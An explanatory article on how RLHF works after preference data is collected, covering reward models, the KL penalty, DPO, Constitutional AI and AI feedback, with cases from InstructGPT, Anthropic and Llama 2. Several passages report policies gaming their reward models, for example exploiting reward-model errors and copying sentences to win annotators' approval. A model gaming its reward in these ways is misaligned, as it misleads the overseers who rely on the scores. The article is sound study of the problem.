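# Human input in RLHF after preference data is collected, and what the automated stages can hide

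## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to give any answer a single score. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Most of the computation happens in this last stage, where the reward model scores every answer and nobody has to read them.

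RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several steps in post-training, which turns a model that has only learned to predict text into a usable assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert groups it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and describes its contribution as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers of leading models still collect human comparisons. For example, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the workers it engages through data platforms in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026).

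### From a pretrained model to preference labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the recipe that later work treats as standard, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. It starts with a pretrained model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. For example, Lambert prompts the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar.

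In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The fine-tuned model can hold a conversation. It is also the starting point for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy later serves as a reference.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains why developers switch to comparisons rather than continuing to write example answers. Tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

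The fine-tuned model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator records which is better as a preference label. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the longer one. The label does not show whether that was because of the correct name, the advice or the full sentence.

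Labels also don't record how strong a preference is or whether either response is correct. Both may be wrong, since the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative on the screen. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes annotation screens with an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then reduce these ratings to a plain A or B for training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that pairwise comparison "may hide intensity of preference". Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example of how this can matter in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An annotator always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits the labels will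 rank A higher.

To get more labels from each sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at once, so each ranking contained six to 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

### The reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). It can be smaller than the model it helps train. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train language models with up to 175 billion.

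Annotators never supply scores, only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 2.3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

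Suppose response A scores 2.3 and response B scores 1.3. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 0.731, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% for a gap of zero and 88% for a gap of 2.0.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other))

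When the gap is 1.0, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. If 73 out of 100 labels on this pair favour A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.0. The formula treats the remaining 27 labels as chance. The best-fitting gap is the same whether those labels came from careless clicking or from 27 people with a settled preference for B.

In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators. Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so by this measure a reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator would have, which is probably close to the best one could expect. The models still failed to predict more than a quarter of the choices, and the accuracy figures don't show whether those failures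 were random or concentrated on particular topics, styles or groups of people.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

The language model being trained is now called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. It begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model. The training program draws a prompt, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts from customers, "without any human labels".

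Pure maximisation of the score goes wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited sample of responses, and it becomes unreliable on text unlike that sample. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction from a company that hosts open models, describes the result: the policy can drift into gibberish that nonetheless earns a high reward. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, the objective is to maximise

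average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours responses the starting model would rarely give. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use to train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Define a new distribution q by reweighting the starting model:

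q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Some algebra turns the objective for a single prompt into −β · KL(π ‖ q) + β · log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals q. The ideal policy is therefore the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response, and PPO only approximates the solution.

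The constant cancels when one compares two responses, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). With a gap of 1.0 and β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If the starting model gave the two responses equally often, the ideal policy gives A in 88% of the cases where it gives either. If the starting model gave B four times as often as A, the ideal policy gives A nearly twice as often as B. At β = 1 the factor would be 2.7, which matches the odds that the reward model predicts for annotators, and at β = 0.1 it would be about 22,000. The developer's choice of β can therefore turn a 73–27 split among annotators into a mild preference or a near-certainty in the policy.

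Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without changing the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the method's KL divergence from the original policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only about 5.9 for a thousand responses.

Real projects usually repeat these stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, the reward model and the evaluation prompts. As training changes the policy, the old labels cover responses it no longer gives, and Casper and colleagues point out that the policy tends to move toward regions where the reward model is inaccurate. The usual remedy is on-policy data, meaning preference labels on responses from the current policy or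 a recent version of it. People also do other work during and after training, from choosing prompts to judging the finished model.

### Three problems that more labels do not average out

Annotators misclick, get tired and skim. If each label on a pair has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels is right 94% of the time, and the majority of fifteen is right 99.6% of the time. Paying for more labels per pair therefore corrects most of this random labelling error. The error still affects a Bradley-Terry reward model, because flipped labels pull the observed split towards even, which shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores but doesn't change their order.

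Annotator disagreement means that annotators prefer different responses in the same pair. In an example from Lambert's textbook, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt response tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one begins by acknowledging the stress. Suppose six annotators in ten prefer the warm response, four prefer the blunt one, and each would choose the same way again next week. Adding a hundred annotators would measure the 60–40 split more precisely but wouldn't correct it, because it doesn't come from mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in well-known RLHF projects, and object that current techniques model the differences as noise, so the majority wins. An agreement rate alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement is noise, because careless choices and firmly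 held preferences can both lower it.

Label drift is a change over time in how the same pair of responses would be labelled. Zuma was president until February 2018, so an annotator comparing the two responses to the South African question in 2017 would have had good reason to prefer "Jacob Zuma". A thousand labels from 2017 would have pushed the reward model further towards an answer that would soon be wrong. Tastes and labelling instructions change too, and those changes are harder to handle than changes in facts because they usually have no date to look up. More labels help only if they are new, and new labels contradict the old ones instead of averaging with them.

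Reward misspecification is a lasting difference between what the reward model scores highly and what the developers want. Say that a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Annotators with no medical training and two minutes per item may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. They will tend to make the same mistake, so hiring more of them only strengthens the error. Casper and colleagues describe a real case from robotics in which annotators judged a simulated hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as though it was reaching for the object.

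Misspecification can occur even when the labels are correct. If the better response in most pairs is also the longer one, a reward model that scores length will fit the data well, and more pairs of the same kind will not reveal the problem. (Casper and colleagues call this misgeneralisation and reserve "misspecification" for wrong assumptions about the people giving feedback; the broad sense covers both.) Disagreement between two groups of annotators can also lead to misspecification, when developers want to serve both groups but the score reflects only the larger one.

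A survey researcher who suspects any of this can go back to the individual answers, but the reinforcement-learning stage has only the score. A 60–40 split becomes a score gap of about 0.4, with no record of who preferred what, when they were asked or what they couldn't check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open language model, is a recent example of how completely this stage can be separated from people's answers. It took its prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but left that dataset's labels out of the training and used an existing open reward model for every reward. The curves it plots for this stage are the training reward, a reward-model score on held-out prompts and the average response length. All three could look normal even if the reward model were wrong about what people want.

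After labelling, the reward model scores outputs in place of people, and anything it failed to learn from their comparisons can no longer affect the reward. The practical questions are how much is lost at that point and how much further human work it would take to find out.

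## What people do after the preference data is collected

The reinforcement-learning stage can run for a day or more without anyone reading a response, but people make many decisions before it starts and after it ends. Reports on three projects from 2022 and 2023 give enough detail to follow those decisions from stage to stage. Ouyang and colleagues describe the basic method behind InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant that Anthropic built at about the same time. *Llama 2* (2023) is Meta's report on the chat model of that name. All three projects are several model generations old, so they are more useful for seeing how people and software divide the work than as a guide to current practice.

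| | Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Bai and colleagues, Anthropic | *Llama 2*, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Rankings of 4–9 responses to each of 33,207 training prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Rounds and timing | Most responses came from the supervised model, some from later policies | Two early collections, then roughly weekly updates for about five weeks | 14 batches at weekly intervals, five successive policies |
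| Near-ties | Dropped ties | Dropped the weakest preferences | Kept, with less weight on the score gap |
| Reward models | One, with 6 billion parameters | Sizes up to 52 billion parameters | Two, for helpfulness and safety |
| Final human check | Ratings on prompts from customers outside the training data | Head-to-head comparisons of models in conversation | Over 4,000 prompts, three annotators each |

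Anthropic's total includes only 22,000 comparisons from the weekly phase, or about one in seven. The rest came from earlier models.

The stages after labelling are much the same in each project.

| Stage | What runs unattended | What a person decides | What remains of the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering labels | Scripts that remove ties and failed quality checks | Which annotators and labels to keep | The full record: each choice, who made it and when |
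| Reward-model training | The whole run | Model size, data mixture, number of passes | Which response won, and sometimes by how much |
| Choice of prompts and β | Random draws from the prompt list | The list, β and any rule for combining scores | Nothing direct, unless someone consults the labels |
| Reinforcement-learning loop | Generating, scoring and updating | Whether to let it continue | One score per response |
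| Monitoring | Plots of the score, the KL divergence and response length | What to plot, and whether to read any responses | Held-out labels, if someone set them aside |
| Choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) | Ranking the checkpoints by score | Which one to keep | Scores, plus any held-out labels |
| New labelling round | Sampling responses from the new policy | Whether to pay for it, and what to ask | The old labels, now next to new ones |
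| Human evaluation | Shuffling responses and counting votes | The prompts, the evaluators and their instructions | Nothing direct, though the new judgements can be compared with the old |
| Release | Collecting users' prompts and ratings | Whether the results are good enough | Only their effect on the policy |

### Filtering the labels and training the reward model

Filtering is the last stage at which the whole record is easy to consult, because developers then choose a simple training format that discards most of it. Anthropic's annotators, for example, could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues left out every comparison at the weakest setting and gave the others equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark a tie when two responses were of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training, so their reward model had no examples of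 pairs that people considered equally good.

Meta kept more. Its annotators chose one of four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure", and the developers added a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) − m)

The margin is large when the annotator found two responses clearly different and small when they were close, so training pushes the scores of clearly different responses further apart. Meta's safety reward model predicted 94% of annotators' choices on the most clearly different safety pairs but only 55% on the closest pairs, barely better than chance. The developers argued that accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the policy. This is reasonable if the close pairs really are close, but a pair can also look close on average because two groups of annotators hold strong and opposite preferences.

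Developers can deliberately filter out disagreement. Meta's annotators also recorded whether each response in the safety data was safe. The developers excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed that people would also consider the safer response better. This removed any preferences that contradicted their belief. In 18% of the remaining pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

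Developers also filter the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates partly on agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on which texts were sensitive. Bai and colleagues instead picked out roughly 20 prolific annotators, who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, and judged their writing by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They measured agreement between researchers and annotators only afterwards, and it was about 63%.

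For an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues bought labels from Scale AI. Scale mixed test items on which several trusted annotators had agreed into the annotators' work, and removed people who did badly on them. The published label counts leave out discarded work, so they understate how much labelling people did.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right filter depends on the annotators' role. If they extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, the developers can overrule them freely. If they supply evidence about what a community finds offensive, their disagreement is part of the evidence. If they have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, it makes little sense to remove them for disagreeing with one another.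 Scale's test items suit the first role well but the last one poorly, because they select for people who answer as the trusted annotators did.

Reward-model training needs little attention once someone has chosen the data and the settings. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the labels only once because further passes quickly made the model worse on new pairs. They used a 6-billion-parameter model partly because training was sometimes unstable at 175 billion. Meta's choice to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had more effect on how people's preferences were represented. The two goals sometimes conflict, and one model would have had to learn both. Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing.

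### Choosing the prompts and β

The prompts for reinforcement learning need no labels, so developers can take them from anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs only from customers, although annotators had written 6,623 of the prompts in the labelled set. They also capped the number of prompts from any one customer at 200 and removed personal information. The choice of prompts matters because a fault in the reward model does more damage when the affected topic comes up often in training.

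InstructGPT's developers set β to 0.02, a very weak penalty. In the formula for the ideal policy, the score gap of 0.4 left by a 60–40 split would then multiply the odds of the majority's response by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Training normally stops well short of that ideal. In a simple test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal reward, and their policies were still some way below it after two million responses. People choose both β and the number of updates, and both limit how far training changes the policy.

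Some of these decisions depend on evidence other than preference labels. The first reinforcement-learning versions of InstructGPT got worse at public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates repaired this, while raising β a hundredfold in a small version of the model did not. The developers used the test results and the reward-model score to choose how much text to mix in. Annotators' ratings hardly changed with the exact amount, so the ratings probably would not have been enough to make that choice.

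Meta needed another rule to combine its two scores into one. The training program used the safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test labels, a threshold of 0.15 caught 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. The developers chose when safety should outweigh helpfulness, and no annotator compared the two in that form.

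β can also change during a run. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target for the KL divergence and let software adjust β by up to 2% at each update to reach it.

### The reinforcement-learning loop and the sign error

In one run of the loop that trained InstructGPT, the reward model scored 256,000 responses, or about 7.7 for each of the 33,207 training prompts whose responses people had ranked. Annotators had read between four and nine responses per prompt, so the reward model scored about as many responses in that run as they had read. The developers trained three sizes of model, which brings the figure to at least 23 per ranked prompt.

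Other projects had very different ratios. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million responses through reward models trained on at most 60,000 labels, or at least 33 responses per label. Meta's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each. That comes to between 102,000 and 205,000 responses, at most about one for every seven comparisons people had made. (This leaves out rejection sampling, in which the policy trained on the winners of best-of-N sampling.)

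There is therefore not always much more automatic scoring than human work. It matters more that no person has compared the responses in the training loop.

Each iteration took about 330 seconds for Meta's largest model, so a full run took between 18 and 37 hours. Somebody could watch a whole run, but in practice people leave it unattended for part of that time.

Ziegler and colleagues describe one such night, when they were training a model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. A code change had reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that annotators would like least. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy towards the lowest-scoring text while keeping it close to natural language. The labelling instructions had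 told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy quickly learned to write only that, even when the starting passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out once training had finished.

In this case the labels were sound and the reward model had learned them well. The policy could find maximally bad text because the reward model accurately predicted what annotators disliked. The mistake came later, in the code that passed the score to the training algorithm, so collecting more labels would not have prevented it.

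The researchers suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, by letting any annotator halt a training run. This only works if annotators are reading the policy's current responses, as they did in some of this project's runs. An automatic alarm might have been enough here, since the original reward model's score would have been falling when it should have been rising. Such an alarm would be much less useful against a reward model that gives high scores to bad responses, because the score would then rise.

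A second reward model gives a better check on training than the training score alone. Bai and colleagues split their labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first to train the policy and the second only to check it. The two models' scores agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. This method can't catch errors that both halves share, such as a preference among all the annotators for confident answers.

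Meta ran a similar check with a second reward model trained on a range of public preference datasets. The developers saw no divergence and suspected that their frequent updates had helped. The second model learned from different annotators and different responses, so it could in principle catch mistakes specific to Meta's own labels.

### Choosing a checkpoint and labelling again

A training run produces several possible policies, and researchers often use the reward model to make the first selection between them. Ouyang and colleagues chose their supervised models by reward-model score because they found that it predicted human preferences better than the usual training measure. They also held a contest to find a good introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for one, and the text with the higher reward-model score won.

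To save time and money, Meta also compared candidates by reward-model score first and asked people to evaluate only the major versions. People reading the responses still found that the third version had become worse at writing rhyming poems, although overall results had kept improving. Meta had trained each version only on the best responses from the previous one. The developers added the best responses from all earlier versions and reported that this dealt with the problem.

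New labelling rounds bring people back into the process. Meta collected on-policy data before each round of tuning. During the same work, annotators also compared the new policy with the previous one, which let the developers check for regressions at no extra cost. In the last phase of Anthropic's project, Bai and colleagues often gave annotators several policies at once for the same reason.

The annotators, as well as the responses, can change between rounds of data collection. Bai and colleagues warn that their group of annotators changed over the project and probably got better at the work. A later label may therefore differ from an earlier one because the policy changed, a different person gave the label, or the same person had more experience. To separate these causes, the developers would need annotators to label the same pairs again.

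Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep people involved throughout. In their online runs, annotators labelled responses from the current policy while training continued, and the developers' software retrained the reward model 19 times. A formula set how many labels had to exist at each point:

labels needed after n responses = N₀ + (N − N₀) · [1 − (1 − n/T)²]

N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N the final number and T the total number of responses in the run. By halfway through the run, the software required three quarters of the remaining N − N₀ labels. If annotators fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

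This arrangement gave the best results on summaries, though not on the simpler style tasks, and it was hard to run. A bug in any part stopped everything. Quality control was also difficult at that speed, and by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have reached the reward model. The researchers often discovered drops in label quality only after a run was over. They concluded that working in batches would be better: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect more.

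Later projects mostly followed that pattern. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. Old labels could therefore still influence the reward model after Meta had stopped using them to train the policy directly.

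### Human evaluation and release

A final human evaluation seems the natural place to find out what the score missed, though the results depend heavily on who the evaluators are and what they are told. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were the qualities the researchers really cared about. A policy that had learned the training labels perfectly could therefore be marked down in the final evaluation. The developers knew about this conflict, and they left to later work the harder question of when a model should refuse a request.

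The InstructGPT researchers also collected judgments from annotators who had given no training labels. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did, so the result did not just reflect the preferences of the people who had trained the policy.

Ziegler and colleagues show why that precaution is useful. Their annotators preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. This looked too good, and it turned out to be because the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspect that annotators used copying as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the habit affected the training labels and also raised the policy's scores in the evaluation, since people from the same company did both the labeling and the evaluation. The researchers found the problem by measuring how much text the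 policy copied.

Meta's human evaluation of its chat model was large by the standards of 2023, but none of the roughly 4,000 prompts covered coding or reasoning. In longer conversations, evaluators judged only the final response. The developers list both as limitations. The results could support releasing the model as a general conversational assistant, but they provided much less evidence about its use as a programming tool.

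Users supply information after a model is released. OpenAI gave customers an early InstructGPT model trained only on written examples, and many of their prompts became training prompts for later versions. Lambert describes two other common methods. An application may show two responses and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single response. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models. The feedback comes from the person who wanted the response, which is an advantage over an annotator guessing what someone else meant.

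### Buying labels from a vendor

Developers often buy preference labels from specialist companies, and the contract then affects when people can be involved. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, during which the buyer reviews the labels, explains what is wrong and narrows the task. The buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the new labels improving the model.

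Teams have to book annotators for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so they may not be able to wait for a better policy model. If training goes badly, the last batches still arrive, comparing responses from a model the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a final model.

Public figures for the cost of a whole project are rare. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats an estimate from the blog Interconnects that the Llama 2 preference data cost around $8 million. Meta did not supply that number. If it is roughly right, each of the 1.4 million comparisons cost about $5.60. At that price, $500,000 would buy about 89,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than the average of Meta's 14 batches. A smaller developer with that budget, following Meta's collection schedule,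 would run out of money in the first week or two unless it made each round much smaller.

### What developers disclose about current models

The same inventory is much harder to make for the models of 2025 and 2026. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human labels and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. AI feedback means preference labels or scores from a language model, which can be used at the same point in the process as human labels. Anthropic lists preference-selection work for Claude Opus 5, which shows that people still supply some labels, but not how much of the reward depends on them.

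Open projects are only a partial exception. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preferences for training models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference datasets. One reason for the shortage may be that vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the labels.

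Many new teams don't collect human labels. They use AI feedback or download somebody else's reward model, as *Rufus-Air* did. It did not use the human labels that Bai and colleagues had collected. A reader would have to trace the borrowed reward model's training data to find out whose preferences shaped the reward.

Coyne finds that even when developers describe a pipeline, their technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how they chose annotators, worded the instructions, checked the labels and combined conflicting answers. Those reasons matter when interpreting a disagreement rate, because a low rate could mean that people broadly agree or that the developers removed annotators who didn't.

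## The case for little further human labelling

Human labels cost money, and once a dataset captures what people want, further labels mostly repeat that information and add new misclicks. A developer could instead reuse the old labels, ask people only about the pairs that are hard for a model, or write down the rules annotators were supposed to follow and have a language model apply them.

### Labelling once: direct preference optimisation

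Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reuse public preference datasets instead of generating new responses and paying people to compare them. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the earlier formula for the ideal policy, here written π*:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

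Anyone who had the ideal policy could therefore work out the reward from it, apart from the last term. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log[π*(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β · log[π*(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

The reward has now disappeared from the formula. The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training, π, and adjust it until the labels in the dataset are as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is

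loss = −log σ(β · log[π(preferred|x)/π₀(preferred|x)] − β · log[π(other|x)/π₀(other|x)])

This is the reward model's loss with β · log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Both responses are already in the dataset, so the program only has to compute the probability of each one under the policy and the frozen starting model. It needs no reward model and generates no new responses. PPO has to generate new responses because its objective is an average over the policy's own output.

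At the start of training the two models are identical, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. For the earlier pair with a 73–27 split and β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the policy has multiplied the odds of A over B by about 7.4, which is the same change that a perfectly fitted reward model and perfect reinforcement learning would produce. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

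They also prove that the shortcut loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β · log(π/π₀), with the two differing only by a constant for each prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method is much simpler to implement and trains more stably.

The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, the labels came from annotators who had compared the output of a different, similarly trained model, so this tested whether labels could be reused. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's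 26%. This is modest early evidence that old labels can be useful beyond the kind of text they were collected on. The researchers left open how overoptimisation shows up in DPO.

### Writing the rules: Constitutional AI

DPO still needs preference labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model supply the labels about harm. One of their reasons was transparency, since anyone can read a short list of principles and object to one, whereas nobody can work out what tens of thousands of comparisons add up to, even if a company publishes them. Developers can also rewrite a principle without collecting new human labels.

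The researchers wrote 16 principles themselves. They describe the selection as ad hoc and say a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the list. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The program then prompted the model to criticise its answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. It did this four times per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. People had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model generated another 140,335.

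The second stage follows ordinary RLHF, except that a language model supplies the labels. The fine-tuned model gives two responses to a prompt. A separate language model then receives the conversation, one of the principles and both responses as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it assigns to the answers "(A)" and "(B)" become the label, so a label can be 70–30 instead of a choice of one response.

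In a variant, the labelling model wrote out its reasoning before giving its preference. Its probabilities were then nearly always close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting every probability to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this limits the score gap implied by the labels to about 0.4, which is the gap implied when six in ten annotators prefer one response.

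The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of its labels. The model that wrote the first draft answers had also learned from human labels.

Bai and colleagues had people make more than 18,000 comparisons between 24 saved versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, evaluators judged the policies trained with AI labels less harmful than those trained on human labels about harm.

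The comparison was not quite even, however. The evaluators were instructed to prefer a response that explained its objection over one that dodged the question, if both were equally harmless. Annotators had no such instruction when they produced the older human labels, and the researchers think those labels probably favoured dodging. The policy trained on them therefore scored lower partly because it had learned an older standard. This weakens the result as a comparison between human and AI labellers, but it supports the argument for written rules, since the developers could change the principles but not the old labels.

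Even with the rules, someone still had to read the output to notice problems. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and responses seemed to improve.

### How AI labels compare with human labels

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of replacing the annotators. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF more directly. They trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a language model that had no training on the task. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller policy, and people judged the results.

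| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels | Preferred to the supervised model 71% of the time | 63% | 88% of responses harmless |
| Trained on human labels | Preferred to the supervised model 73% of the time | 64% | 76% of responses harmless |
| AI-label policy against human-label policy | 50% | 52% | Not compared in pairs |
| Best agreement between AI labels and annotators | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |

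AI labels had a statistically significant advantage over human labels on harmlessness, where the supervised model scored 64%. The small differences on summaries and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The AI labeller's 78% agreement on summaries is above the 73–77% that an earlier study estimated for agreement between people on the same dataset. The comparison probably overstates the AI labeller's performance, because its figure covers only pairs on which the annotator was highly confident.

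A further test used labels from a model the same size as the policy. These labels matched annotators' on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet people preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large labeller. Supporters of AI feedback can take this as evidence that a reward model averages out many labelling mistakes, but the supervised model may have been too easy to beat for the test to separate good labels from mediocre ones. In another comparison, labels that agreed more closely with annotators' produced a better policy, but the researchers tested only two policies and don't claim much from the result.

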